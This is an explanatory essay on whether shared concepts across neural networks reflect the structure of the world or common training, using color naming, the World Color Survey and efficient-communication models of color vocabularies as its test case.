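# Do shared concepts in neural networks reflect the world or shared training? Lessons from color naming

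## The question and the possible causes of agreement

Neural networks that different companies build and train separately often organize things in similar ways, and color is a simple example. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, fed English color names to an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. The lists formed a rough loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loop of hues in Alibaba's Qwen, a model that takes pictures as well as text, and nearly the same pattern in two others, InternVL and Google's Gemma. Across 100 evenly spaced hues, the patterns of similarity inside these three models correlate at 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect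 match. The OpenAI and Google models both place red next to orange, though no engineer programmed them to.

The two models may agree because red and orange really are alike and any system that learns about color will learn this, or because both models learned people's habits from the text and pictures those people made. In Qwen, the hues that people call green are closer together than their even spacing on the wheel would suggest, which looks like an effect of vocabulary.

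Two learners agree when their concepts are measurably similar, but the similarity alone is not enough to determine why they agree. A shared concept may be an environment-driven universal, which learners form because of how the world is structured, whatever their particular data or design. Or it may be a shared training artifact, which exists because the learners had the same data, architecture, objective or ancestry.

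The difference matters for value learning, the attempt to teach an AI system human values from data instead of from a written list. Some people who hope it will work assume that a concept such as harm is a natural abstraction, a summary of the world that many kinds of mind would reach. If harm is only a convergent abstraction, which learners share while they face similar pressures and data, then a machine's concept could match the human one in every test but differ from it when conditions change.

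### Networks, representations and inductive bias

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the fixed form of the calculation, or which simple operations follow which. The data are the training examples. The objective, which the paper calls the task, is a score for how well the network does on those examples, such as how much probability it gives to the word that comes next in a text. The learning rule starts from random values and changes the adjustable numbers in small steps to improve the score.

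A neural network's representations are the intermediate results it computes between input and output. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes a representation as a long list of numbers, each giving the activity of one artificial neuron. The list defines an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and two inputs have similar representations if their arrows point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" lies close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

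Researchers compare two networks by checking whether concepts have the same pattern of similarities in each, for example whether red is closer to orange than to blue in both. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Comparing the lists of numbers directly makes no sense, because the tenth number in one network has nothing to do with the tenth number in another.

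Data never settle everything a network has to learn. Suppose a network has seen many samples labeled "red" and many labeled "yellow", but nothing in between. It will still give some answer for orange, but countless other rules would fit its examples equally well and give different answers. A learner's tendency to prefer some of these rules over others is its inductive bias. This bias comes from the architecture and the learning rule, but different architectures can have similar biases. Simon and colleagues point to image generators with quite different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

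### What two networks share when they share a concept

People who say that two networks "have the same concept" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the networks sort things into the same categories. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 color samples to several models that take both images and text, and asked each model 100 times per sample to name the color. All the models used a common set of 21 terms, which made up 67.7% of the answers, but they differed in how often they used other terms. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM kept to the common terms in more than 88% of their answers, and Qwen2.5 and JanusPro in only about half. One model used "blue" for samples that another divided into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue".

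A stricter standard is that each concept should have the same neighbors in both networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two image classifiers that do not meet it. They were the same kind of network, trained on the same ten categories of pictures, and they performed about equally well. But the category for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other.

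An even stricter standard requires interchangeable parts, so that a piece of one network's representation works in combination with pieces of another's. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models that simulate how atoms interact. Researchers used a set of reference arrangements of atoms to map all seven models' representations into one space, and could then combine parts of them.

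Similarity in behavior is separate from similarity in representation. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that recognized handwritten digits with matching accuracy but kept different internal representations, depending on what each had learned earlier. The difference lasted through 50,000 steps of shared training, though this result may not carry over to large networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' representations can agree while their reasoning does not. The finding about red and orange concerns which colors are neighbors, so it is little evidence of whether the models would draw the border between the two in the same place.

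### Five possible causes

**The structure of the world.** The months of the year form a circle inside language models, much as hues do. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced the circle to the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The circle largely survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their proof shows that if an underlying variable (here, presumably, the time of year) governs which words appear together, it affects many other words too, and the model can recover the circle from those. Since the world reaches a language model only through its data, it is slightly misleading to ask whether a concept comes from the world or the data. It is more useful to ask whether other data from the same world would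 have produced the same concept.

**A common task or need.** Two systems may form similar concepts because they need to make the same distinctions. An animal that eats ripe fruit benefits from telling red from green, while one that hunts at night may not. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with controlled amounts of overlap in their tasks and data. More overlap in either generally came with more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

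Networks may agree because they share sensors or an architecture. Wavelengths of light run along a line from red to violet, but hues form a wheel because of how human vision compares signals from three kinds of cone cell. Digital cameras record red, green and blue to suit human vision. A network that arranges hues in a full loop has therefore learned something about human vision as well as light.

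Measuring networks before training tests whether architecture alone produces the agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test. After the researchers rotated one model's space to fit another's, the step from "cat" to "dog" pointed in nearly the same direction in Meta's Llama as in Gemma, but such agreement was close to zero between untrained networks. This rules out architecture acting alone, but an inductive bias could still steer networks toward the same solution during training.

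**Common data or ancestry.** Many language models learn from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Shang and colleagues concede that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web text and that complete independence isn't achievable at this scale. They also say that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open problem.

Shared mistakes can help identify this cause, since the truth cannot explain why two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. Two Llama models with a common base did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the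 company Writer matched on 99.87% of their joint errors, although neither company has publicly stated any connection, so models can share ancestry without outsiders knowing. Still, shared errors do not prove shared data, because a plausible wrong option may mislead learners that have nothing in common.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of that correlation would appear even among forecasters that had none of these in common.

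**A flaw in the measurement** can make some similarity scores high even when the relation being tested is absent. One of the three measures that Shang and colleagues computed was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every comparison, including those between untrained networks. The remedy is to compare each score with a null baseline, the score expected without that relation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two confounders that distort the usual scores, and corrects for them by measuring what each score would be if the two sets of representations were unrelated.

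The choice of baseline matters as much as having one. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. The earlier work had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. No matter who writes them, two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a reply on another subject. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the sameness is real.

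Several of these causes can act together. Red and orange could be neighbors in two models because the two colors of light are similar, because human eyes make them seem more similar, because both models were trained on the same web pages, and because the score overstates their agreement. For the same reason, calling an arrangement "universal" is incomplete without saying which learners share it. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) uses the word for trends that hold across varied text-only language models. It reports that these models arrange colors in a way that is partly the same across human languages but matches human color perception only weakly.

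### How far agreement shifts the odds

Agreement counts as evidence for a cause only to the extent that the cause makes agreement more likely than its rivals do. In odds form:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the world fixes the concept ÷ chance of agreement if common data fix it)

Suppose that 9 in 10 pairs of models would share a concept fixed by the world. If the two models in each pair were trained on the same data, 9 in 10 pairs would also share a concept fixed by those data. Agreement would then be equally likely under either explanation, so it wouldn't change the odds between them. If the two models were instead trained on different data, and only 1 in 10 pairs would share a concept fixed by the data, agreement would multiply the odds in favor of the world by nine.

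| Data of the two models | Pairs that agree if the world fixes the concept | Pairs that agree if common data fix it | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 |
| Partly overlapping | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 1.5 |
| Different | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 |

In the last row, someone who began with even odds would end up 90% confident that the agreement reflects the world, and someone who began at 20% would end up at about 69%. In the first row, neither should change their estimate. Testing a hundred more pairs with the same data would not help, because each would have a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

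The factor of nine applies only to the comparison between the world and shared data. A third possibility is that a shared architecture fixes the concept, in which case networks trained on different data would still have a 9 in 10 chance of agreeing. If all three explanations start out equally likely, agreement lowers the probability of the data explanation from 33% to about 5% and raises the other two to 47% each. Separating the world from the architecture requires varying the architecture.

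Quanta Magazine ranks the evidence similarly. Stronger models trained on the same data may resemble each other because they capture the quirks of that data better. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence, and agreement between an image model and a text model is stronger still. That last comparison underlies the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that capable networks are converging on one shared model of reality. Even images and text are not fully independent sources, because people took the photographs and wrote the text.

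### Why color is a good test

Most concepts are hard to test in this way because nobody can say exactly what the learners were looking at. Color is an exception because researchers can show the same physical samples to a villager, a student and a machine. The standard set has 330 color chips, which speakers of many languages named in the World Color Survey. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also tested their models on 330 chips.

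Distances between colors can also be measured. CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, gives every color three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for its position between green and red, and b* for its position between blue and yellow. Distance in this space approximates the difference that people see, though not perfectly. In its simplest form it is the ordinary straight-line distance:

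ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

Two samples that differ by 3 in a\* and 4 in b\* are 5 units apart. Loyola and colleagues give about 2.3 units as the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change people can reliably detect under controlled conditions, so most observers would see that these two samples differ. Researchers can use such a scale to measure how closely a model's distances match human ones.

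Languages divide this space differently, some with few color words and some with many, which provides the variation needed for the odds calculation. Researchers have also turned the main explanations into models whose predictions they can compare with real vocabularies. But speakers of all these languages have much the same eyes, so even wide agreement cannot by itself show whether the cause is the structure of the world or the structure of human vision.

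## The World Color Survey: testing whether color categories are universal

In the 1950s anthropologists commonly taught that each language divides the colors in its own arbitrary way. In 1959 Paul Kay, then a Harvard student, expected to struggle with Tahitian color words but found them easy, according to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*. One word, *ninamu*, covered both green and blue, but most of the others matched categories he already knew, such as red and yellow. Brent Berlin, another anthropologist, had found the same categories among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Tahitian and Tzeltal have no known shared history, so the agreement needed another explanation.

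### Eleven categories from twenty languages

Berlin and Kay (1969), in *Basic Color Terms*, proposed that all languages draw their main color words from a common stock of eleven categories: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. Few languages outside the industrial world have words for all eleven. Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages acquire the words in a partly fixed order:

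white and black → red → green and yellow → blue → brown → purple, pink, orange and gray

Categories within one step can come in any order. A language with a word for blue should already have words for red, green and yellow.

Berlin, Kay and their students interviewed speakers of 20 languages and took descriptions of 78 more from the literature. Kay and Cook describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. The interviewer first asked questions, with no colors in view, to find the smallest set of simple words the speaker could use to name any color. These words were the language's basic color terms, which in English include "red" but not "crimson". The speaker then marked, on a board of 329 color chips, all the chips that each word could name and the best example of each word. The best examples were in nearly the same places on the board across languages, but the boundaries of the categories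 varied.

Psychologists and vision scientists largely accepted Berlin and Kay's findings, but anthropologists attacked them at once. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrial societies, and Berlin and Kay had consulted only one speaker for 19 of the 20 (Ocelák, 2013, *Carving up the rainbow*). They did the interviews around San Francisco, and every speaker also knew English. The speakers may have agreed because they had all absorbed the same habits from English or industrial life, which would make the eleven categories an artifact of shared training.

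Critics also objected that Berlin and Kay had judged by eye whether colors from different languages clustered together, and people sometimes see clusters in randomly scattered points. The anthropologist John Lucy went further and argued that the procedure guaranteed its result, since the investigator decides which color a foreign category "counts as". His criticism had some merit, since the early stages of the 1969 sequence had a category called "green", which Kay relabeled in 1975 as green-or-blue.

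### How the survey worked

Berlin, Kay and their colleagues began the World Color Survey in 1976 to meet these objections. Fieldworkers from SIL International, an organization of missionary linguists, collected the data in the remote communities where they lived. The survey covers 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, spoken in small, nonindustrial societies from Ivory Coast to Papua New Guinea. The fieldworkers' instructions were to recruit at least 25 speakers of each language, preferably people who spoke no other language. The average was 24, though a few languages had far fewer, such as Amarakaeri in Peru with six.

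The fieldworkers used 330 chips from the Munsell Color Company. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each in the most saturated version available, and the other ten ran from white through gray to black. A fieldworker showed the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and wrote down the short name the speaker gave each one. The speaker then saw the whole array for the first time and picked the best example of each basic term.

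The survey also dropped the preliminary interview. Fieldworkers instead identified a language's basic terms from the names people gave the chips, which left less room for an investigator's expectations. Some room remained, because fieldworkers still had to decide which names were basic, and how strictly they could hold speakers to short names varied with the language and local culture.

### Kay and Regier's test

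Researchers could not use the survey's data to answer Lucy's criticism while they compared color charts by eye. Kay and Regier (2003) replaced this comparison with a calculation in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*.

They began by finding a single center for each color word. For each speaker, they averaged the CIELAB positions of all the chips the speaker had named with that word. They then averaged the results across all the speakers who used the word. Since this average could fall where there was no chip, they moved it to the most similar chip in the array.

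Next they measured how closely the centers of different languages clustered. For every word in one language they found the nearest word in another, and they added up these distances over all words and all pairs of languages:

D = Σ (all ordered pairs of languages A, B) Σ (all words a in A) distance from a to the nearest word in B

A low D means that color words from different languages tend to fall in the same places. The calculation doesn't require anyone to decide which word in a language means "green", so it avoids the step Lucy objected to.

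D is hard to interpret on its own, because any 110 vocabularies would produce some total. Kay and Regier needed to know what D would be if each language placed its color categories independently of the others. To estimate this, they made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey, rotating each language's category centers around the hue circle by a different random angle. If a language's word for red moved to orange, for example, all its other words shifted by the same angle.

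Scattering the words at random would have been simpler but would have produced a misleading baseline. Any useful vocabulary spreads its words out, and this alone brings the words of different languages fairly close together. Suppose that every language had four words, spaced 90 degrees apart on a hue circle, and that each language started from an arbitrary point. The positions of the categories in one language would be unrelated to those in another. Yet no word could be more than 45 degrees from the nearest word in another language, and the average distance would be 22.5 degrees. Four words scattered independently would sometimes bunch together and leave wide gaps, so a baseline made this way would have an average distance of 36 degrees, and the arbitrary languages would seem to have similar categories by comparison.

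Rotation avoids the mistake because it preserves the spacing within each language. The average distance in the rotated versions would also be 22.5 degrees, so the test would correctly find no agreement.

In the real survey, D was well below its lowest value in the 1,000 artificial versions (p < 0.001), so color words from different languages fall in the same places more often than chance and sensible spacing can explain. Because the rotation changes only hue, the artificial versions keep any agreement between languages about dark and light words. The difference in D therefore reflects agreement about hue specifically.

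Kay and Regier then measured the distance from each word in the survey to the nearest word in each of the 20 languages from 1969. The total distance was again lower than in any of the 1,000 rotated versions. It was still lower when they removed Ibibio, Pomo and Tzeltal, the only unwritten languages of nonindustrial societies in the older set. This result is the best answer to the objection that the 1969 languages agreed because of industrial contact, since the survey's speakers had had much less contact of that kind.

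Kay and Regier also found that the survey's speakers often centered their color categories where the eleven English categories are centered. The chips at the English centers had an average of 153 individual speakers' category centers each, compared with 61 for each of the other chips. English blue, green, purple and brown lie at or very near peaks in the survey, but red and yellow lie a little to the side. Kay and Regier suggest that most of the survey's languages group pink with red and orange with yellow, which would shift the centers of those categories.

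The test does not control for every source of agreement. For example, it rotates related languages independently, so it counts similarities they inherited from a common ancestor as agreement. But the survey covers 45 language families, so common descent is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The chips are a harder problem, because every speaker saw the same ones. They are not equally vivid, since the most saturated yellow available differs in strength from the most saturated blue-green. Levinson (2001), in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, mentions an early claim that this array favors the eleven categories. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, makes a similar point about saturation when discussing a later study. If color names tend to center on vivid chips in every language, some of the agreement could come from the chips. Rotating the languages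 would not expose this, because the artificial words would no longer line up with the vivid chips.

### One word for green and blue

Most of the survey's languages have a single word for green and blue, which linguists call a "grue" term. If the world's languages drew on eleven categories, it is not obvious why so many would merge two of them. Kay and Regier's map of the survey also has a peak between English green and English blue, where the center of a grue term would fall.

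Universalists, who defended Berlin and Kay's approach, answered that a grue term is a composite of two categories that the language has not yet separated. Speakers' choices of the best example of grue give this some support. *Why GRUE?* quotes a summary of fieldwork in which 97% of the best examples for the grue term in Aguaruna were blue. About a quarter of 40 Tzeltal speakers also chose blue. Speakers of an Eskimo language chose green or blue but never blue-green, even though it is the middle of the category.

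These findings fit the idea of common reference points but not the fixed order. Berlin and Kay had said that green comes before blue, which conflicts with a grue term whose best example is blue. Other composite terms posed further problems, such as the single word for yellow, green and blue in Karajá, a language of Brazil. Ocelák notes that by the late 1990s Kay and a colleague were describing nine types of vocabulary across five stages, where the 1969 theory had a single sequence. Because the revised theory allows more patterns, it is easier to reconcile with the data, and its later successes are weaker evidence for it.

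### Berinmo and the dispute over boundaries

The best-known counterexample is Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic color terms. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, studied how its speakers name and remember colors. On their account, convention largely sets the boundaries of color categories in each language. The main restriction is that a word that covers two colors must also cover those in between. The best example of a category, on this view, is the middle of the region its word covers.

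Their memory experiments seemed to support this. In the task, which Davidoff and Fagot describe in *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories*, participants saw a color and, five seconds later, had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when one color in the pair was green and the other blue than when both were green. Berinmo speakers had no such advantage at the green–blue boundary, which their language does not mark, but they did have one at a Berinmo boundary that English lacks.

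Kay and Regier (2007), in *Color naming universals*, reply that the relativists had treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether local convention largely determines how a language names colors. The second is whether differences in naming go along with differences in memory and perception. The memory results bear on the second question. Speakers could remember colors better across their own language's color boundaries even if the boundaries in all languages came from a small range of options.

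On the first question, Berinmo is fairly ordinary. Kay and Regier compared it with eight languages in the survey that also have five basic terms. All nine have separate words for dark colors, light colors, and the regions around red and yellow, plus one word that covers both green and blue. The boundaries are similar too, even though some of the languages are from other continents. Berinmo looks unusual next to English mainly because English has eleven basic terms. Davidoff and Fagot reply that vocabularies of the same size still differ in ways that biology does not explain. This is true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the categories are arbitrary.

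The two sides also made different predictions about best examples. If a best example is just the middle of a category, best examples should vary across languages as much as category centers do. Regier, Kay and Cook tested this in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories* (2005) by measuring the distance from each survey language to the languages in the 1969 study, first using centers and then using best examples. The total distance was about 12% smaller for best examples, a modest but consistent difference.

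Across the whole survey, speakers most often picked the lightest chip (2,048 choices) and the darkest (1,988), followed by a yellow (752), a red (668), a green (351) and a blue (253). Agreement on the lightest and darkest chips is least surprising, because they are the ends of the scale. Speakers chose the green and blue chips much less often, so the "universal" reference points are not equally well supported.

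Regier and colleagues then tested whether best examples could predict the boundaries. Their model placed a bell-shaped region around each of Berinmo's five best examples and assigned each chip to the region with the highest density there. It matched 90% of the chips to the right word, or 84% when they replaced Berinmo's own best examples with the most popular ones in the survey. However, they had tuned the widths of the five regions to the Berinmo data, so, as they acknowledge, a reasonable fit was to be expected.

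### Words that mean more than color

Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, has four basic color terms, which translate roughly as black, white, red and green. The terms also convey whether a thing is wet or dry, fresh or withered, which the translations leave out. *Hanunoo Color Categories* gives the example of a shiny, wet, brown piece of newly cut bamboo, which speakers call *malatuy* ("green") rather than *marara* ("red"). Lucy made a similar argument about Zuni, a language of the American Southwest.

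Kay and Cook reply that, on closer analysis, Hanunóo and Zuni both fit the universal pattern. That may be true of how their speakers sort chips, but the chips are all equally dry and differ only in color, so a survey that uses nothing else cannot detect the part of a word's meaning that has to do with freshness. Kay and Regier therefore measured agreement about which colors a word applies to, and two words could apply to exactly the same colors and still mean different things. A test that compares two neural networks on a single set of inputs has the same limitation.

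Levinson studied a language that fits the theory less well, Yélî Dnye, spoken on Rossel Island, off Papua New Guinea. It has no word for "color", and speakers ask about a thing's color by asking what its body is like. The usual words for red and white are doubled forms of the names of a red parrot and a white cockatoo. The vocabulary also leaves parts of the color space without any established name. This is more damaging for the theory, because Berlin and Kay's successors had assumed that every language covers the whole space. But Levinson found that the words for white, black and red were the first to become systematic, as the 1969 sequence predicts.

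### Different systems within one language

Kay and Regier gave each word in a language one center, but speakers of the same language often use a word differently. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, analyzed the 2,367 speakers individually and found that their ways of naming colors fell into three to six types, called motifs. One speaker might have separate words for green and blue while a neighbor used a single word for both. The same motifs appeared in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages contained several.

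This is a problem for both sides. If culture alone determined color categories, members of one small community should resemble each other more than they resemble strangers on another continent. And if each language stood at a definite stage in a fixed sequence, its speakers should not be spread over several stages. Because speakers differ, an average over them can describe a system that hardly anyone uses. Researchers who need a single vocabulary for each language have to set a cutoff for which words to include. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* (2026), for instance, counts a word only if at least 60% of participants used it for at least one chip.

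*Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, had no name for many of the colors they saw and agreed little on the names of most others. Yet when the researchers compared how individuals used their words, the familiar categories appeared in rudimentary form across the community as a whole. This study prompted Witzel's warning about saturation, and Lindsey and colleagues replied that the issue did not affect their conclusions.

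People also differ in what they see as a pure color. Jameson, in *Culture and Cognition* (2005), cites experiments in which people with normal vision disagreed by up to four of the 40 hue steps about which chip was, for example, a green with no trace of blue or yellow. Because people differ even within a single culture, Jameson doubts that a shared perception of pure colors explains why languages agree. Jameson proposes instead that vocabularies become similar because people everywhere have similar minds and similar things to communicate. Jameson therefore disputes the universalists' explanation of the agreement more than the agreement itself.

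### What remains of the 1969 theory

The claim that there is a fixed inventory of color categories has not held up. Kay and Regier themselves describe tendencies that hold for the world's languages "viewed as a statistical aggregate", and accept that languages differ in how many categories they have and where the boundaries lie. Kay and Cook report that a few languages violate even these tendencies, though not the languages that critics had cited. Ocelák defends the survey against the relativists but would exclude some of its data because of distorting factors.

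The tendency of languages to share color categories is well supported, and even spacing of color words does not fully explain it. If an undocumented language has five color terms, we can predict with some confidence that one will center near red and another will cover both green and blue. It is much harder to predict exactly where speakers stop using the word for red, or whether they all stop at the same place. The survey's results make English and industrial contact poor explanations for this pattern, but the survey could not vary human eyesight and did not measure what people in each place needed to talk about. Later researchers tried to derive the pattern from such constraints, starting with the idea that a good vocabulary conveys a lot with few words.

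## Efficient communication as an explanation of color vocabularies

According to the theory of efficient communication, real color vocabularies are good compromises between being easy to learn and being precise. A language with a single color word would be easy to learn, but a listener couldn't tell from the word which color the speaker meant. Naming each of the 330 chips separately would be very precise, but the names would be nearly impossible to remember. If there are only a few good compromises, unrelated languages could arrive at the same ones without contact, common descent or a fixed inventory of categories.

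### Dividing an uneven color space

If colors were spread evenly, like points on a smooth ball, there would be no reason to put a category border in one place rather than another. But the 330 chips form a lumpy shape in CIELAB. The most vivid reds and yellows stick out, while the less saturated blues and greens form hollows. Jraissati and Douven describe the usual explanation in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (2017). Two of the three kinds of cone cell respond most to overlapping ranges of medium and long wavelengths, which makes people more sensitive to differences among reds, yellows and greens than to those between green and blue.

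In 1997 Jameson and a colleague, D'Andrade, suggested that this unevenness and a preference for informative names could together explain why languages have similar color categories. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) turned the suggestion into a calculation in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*. Their principle was that a good set of categories puts similar colors together and dissimilar ones apart. They first converted the distance between two chips into a similarity:

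similarity = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

Chips that are 10 units apart in CIELAB have a similarity of 0.90. At 30 units it is 0.41, and at 60 units only 0.03. The score of a vocabulary then adds up one number for every pair of chips:

score = Σ (pairs with the same name) similarity + Σ (pairs with different names) (1 − similarity)

Two colors add more to the score by sharing a name than by having different names if their similarity is above one half, which means they are less than about 26 units apart. No vocabulary can get the higher score from every pair, because chains of close neighbors connect distant colors, such as green and blue or red and yellow. The best vocabulary is the one with the highest total score.

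A computer can't try every way of dividing 330 chips, so Regier, Kay and Khetarpal started from a random division into three, four, five or six categories. They took the chips one at a time, moved each to the category that raised the score most, and repeated this until the division stopped changing. They did this from 20 random starts for each number of categories and kept the best result. The best divisions closely resembled those of real languages in the World Color Survey. With six categories, the categories matched white, black, red, yellow, green and blue. Jraissati and Douven repeated the search with different algorithms and got nearly the same divisions.

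In a second test, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal rotated each language's own categories through the chart's 40 hue columns, much as Kay and Regier had done earlier, but this time to see whether the categories suit the shape of color space. If color space were even, every rotated version would score the same. Most languages scored highest in their real position. Among the 15 survey languages with six color terms, Jraissati and Douven found that 13 did, and that Buglere, a language of Panama, scored highest one column away. If position made no difference, each language would have a 1 in 40 chance of scoring highest in its real position, and we would expect fewer than one of the 15 to do so.

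The model does much worse with eleven terms. Jraissati and Douven found that the best division into eleven categories has no red, because it splits the French *rouge* between orange and a dark purple. It also has a cyan and a teal, which French does not name separately. Ten of the rotated versions of French scored higher than French itself. So did 841 of 1,000 random vocabularies, made by picking eleven random points in color space and assigning each chip to the nearest. Languages with six terms did better, but still beat only about 654 of 1,000 random vocabularies on average, a much weaker result than the one from rotation.

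### The information bottleneck model

The 2007 score has two other limitations. It requires choosing the number of categories in advance, and it allows each chip only one name, although speakers often disagree on what to call a chip. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed a model that avoids both limitations. It uses the information bottleneck (IB), a 1999 method for compressing data while keeping the information that matters for some purpose.

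The model describes a speaker who wants a listener to think of a particular color. Because people perceive colors imprecisely, the model represents the speaker's meaning as a bell-shaped probability distribution in CIELAB, centered on the intended chip, rather than as a single point. The distribution's width corresponds to the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart.

The speaker chooses a word for this meaning and may choose different words on different occasions. The listener hears the word and averages the clouds it could stand for, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The model also requires a need distribution, which specifies how often speakers want to refer to each color.

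In the formulas, M is the speaker's meaning, W is the word and U is the color. The complexity of a vocabulary is the amount of information that the word carries about the meaning:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here p(m) is how often meaning m comes up, q(w|m) is the probability that the speaker uses word w for it, and q(w) is how often the word is used overall. If the speaker always says the same word, complexity is zero. Eight equally common words with sharp borders have a complexity of 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. Blurred borders lower the complexity, because the choice of word depends less strictly on the meaning.

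Accuracy, I(W;U), is the amount of information that the word carries about the color. A vocabulary with high accuracy gives the listener a cloud close to the speaker's. The best vocabulary is the one that minimizes

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

The number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. The best vocabulary has a single word for everything when β is 1 or less, and a separate name for every color when β is extremely large. The best vocabularies for values in between trace a curve that gives the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

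### An example with four colors

Suppose there are only four colors, red, yellow, green and blue, which lie on a ring in that order and are equally likely to come up. Each meaning assigns probability 1/2 to its own color and 1/4 to each neighboring color. When the speaker means red, the probabilities are 1/2 for red, 1/4 for yellow, 1/4 for blue and 0 for green.

A vocabulary with two words, each for two colors, has a complexity of 1 bit however it pairs the colors, because the speaker is choosing between two equally common words. If one word covers red and yellow, a listener who hears it averages those two clouds and gets probabilities of 3/8 each for red and yellow and 1/8 each for green and blue. This reduces the listener's uncertainty about the color from 2 bits to 1.81 bits, so the word provides about 0.19 bit of information.

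If the word covers red and green instead, the average of the two clouds is 1/4 for every color. The listener learns nothing from the word, although the vocabulary is just as complex.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Objective at β = 3 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, opposites paired | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, neighbors paired | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.89 |
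| Four words | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |

Lower values of the objective are better, so one word is the best of these four vocabularies when β is 3, and four words are best when β is 10. Pairing neighbors happens never to be best in this small example, but it beats pairing opposites whenever β is above zero. Even four words provide only half a bit of information, because the speaker's own meanings are so blurred.

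### How close real languages come to the optimum

Zaslavsky and colleagues measured each language's efficiency by finding the value of β at which its vocabulary comes closest to the best possible one, then expressing the remaining gap in bits of accuracy. The survey's languages and American English fell short of the optimum by 0.18 bit on average. Under a rival theory, which measures a vocabulary's complexity by its number of common words, the average shortfall was 0.70 bit.

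Both figures describe the same languages, so they compare two measures of complexity, not real vocabularies with hypothetical ones. A language with six words and very blurred borders between them looks inefficient if complexity is the number of words, but less so if it is measured in bits. The result is good evidence that bits are the better measure. Whether 0.18 bit is small depends on how well other possible vocabularies would do.

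*On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) compared each survey language with its 39 rotated versions and found that 93% of the languages were more efficient than all 39. If the position of the color categories made no difference, we would expect 2.5%.

The model also explains much of the variation between languages with a single number, β. For a given β, it gives an optimal vocabulary, with the probability of every word for every chip. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these vocabularies with the real ones on a scale of dissimilarity where 0 means identical. The average was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the theory that counts words. They chose the β that best fit each language, but adjusting one number gives little freedom to fit the names of 330 chips. In *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), they conclude that small changes in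 β account "to a large extent" for the differences between languages.

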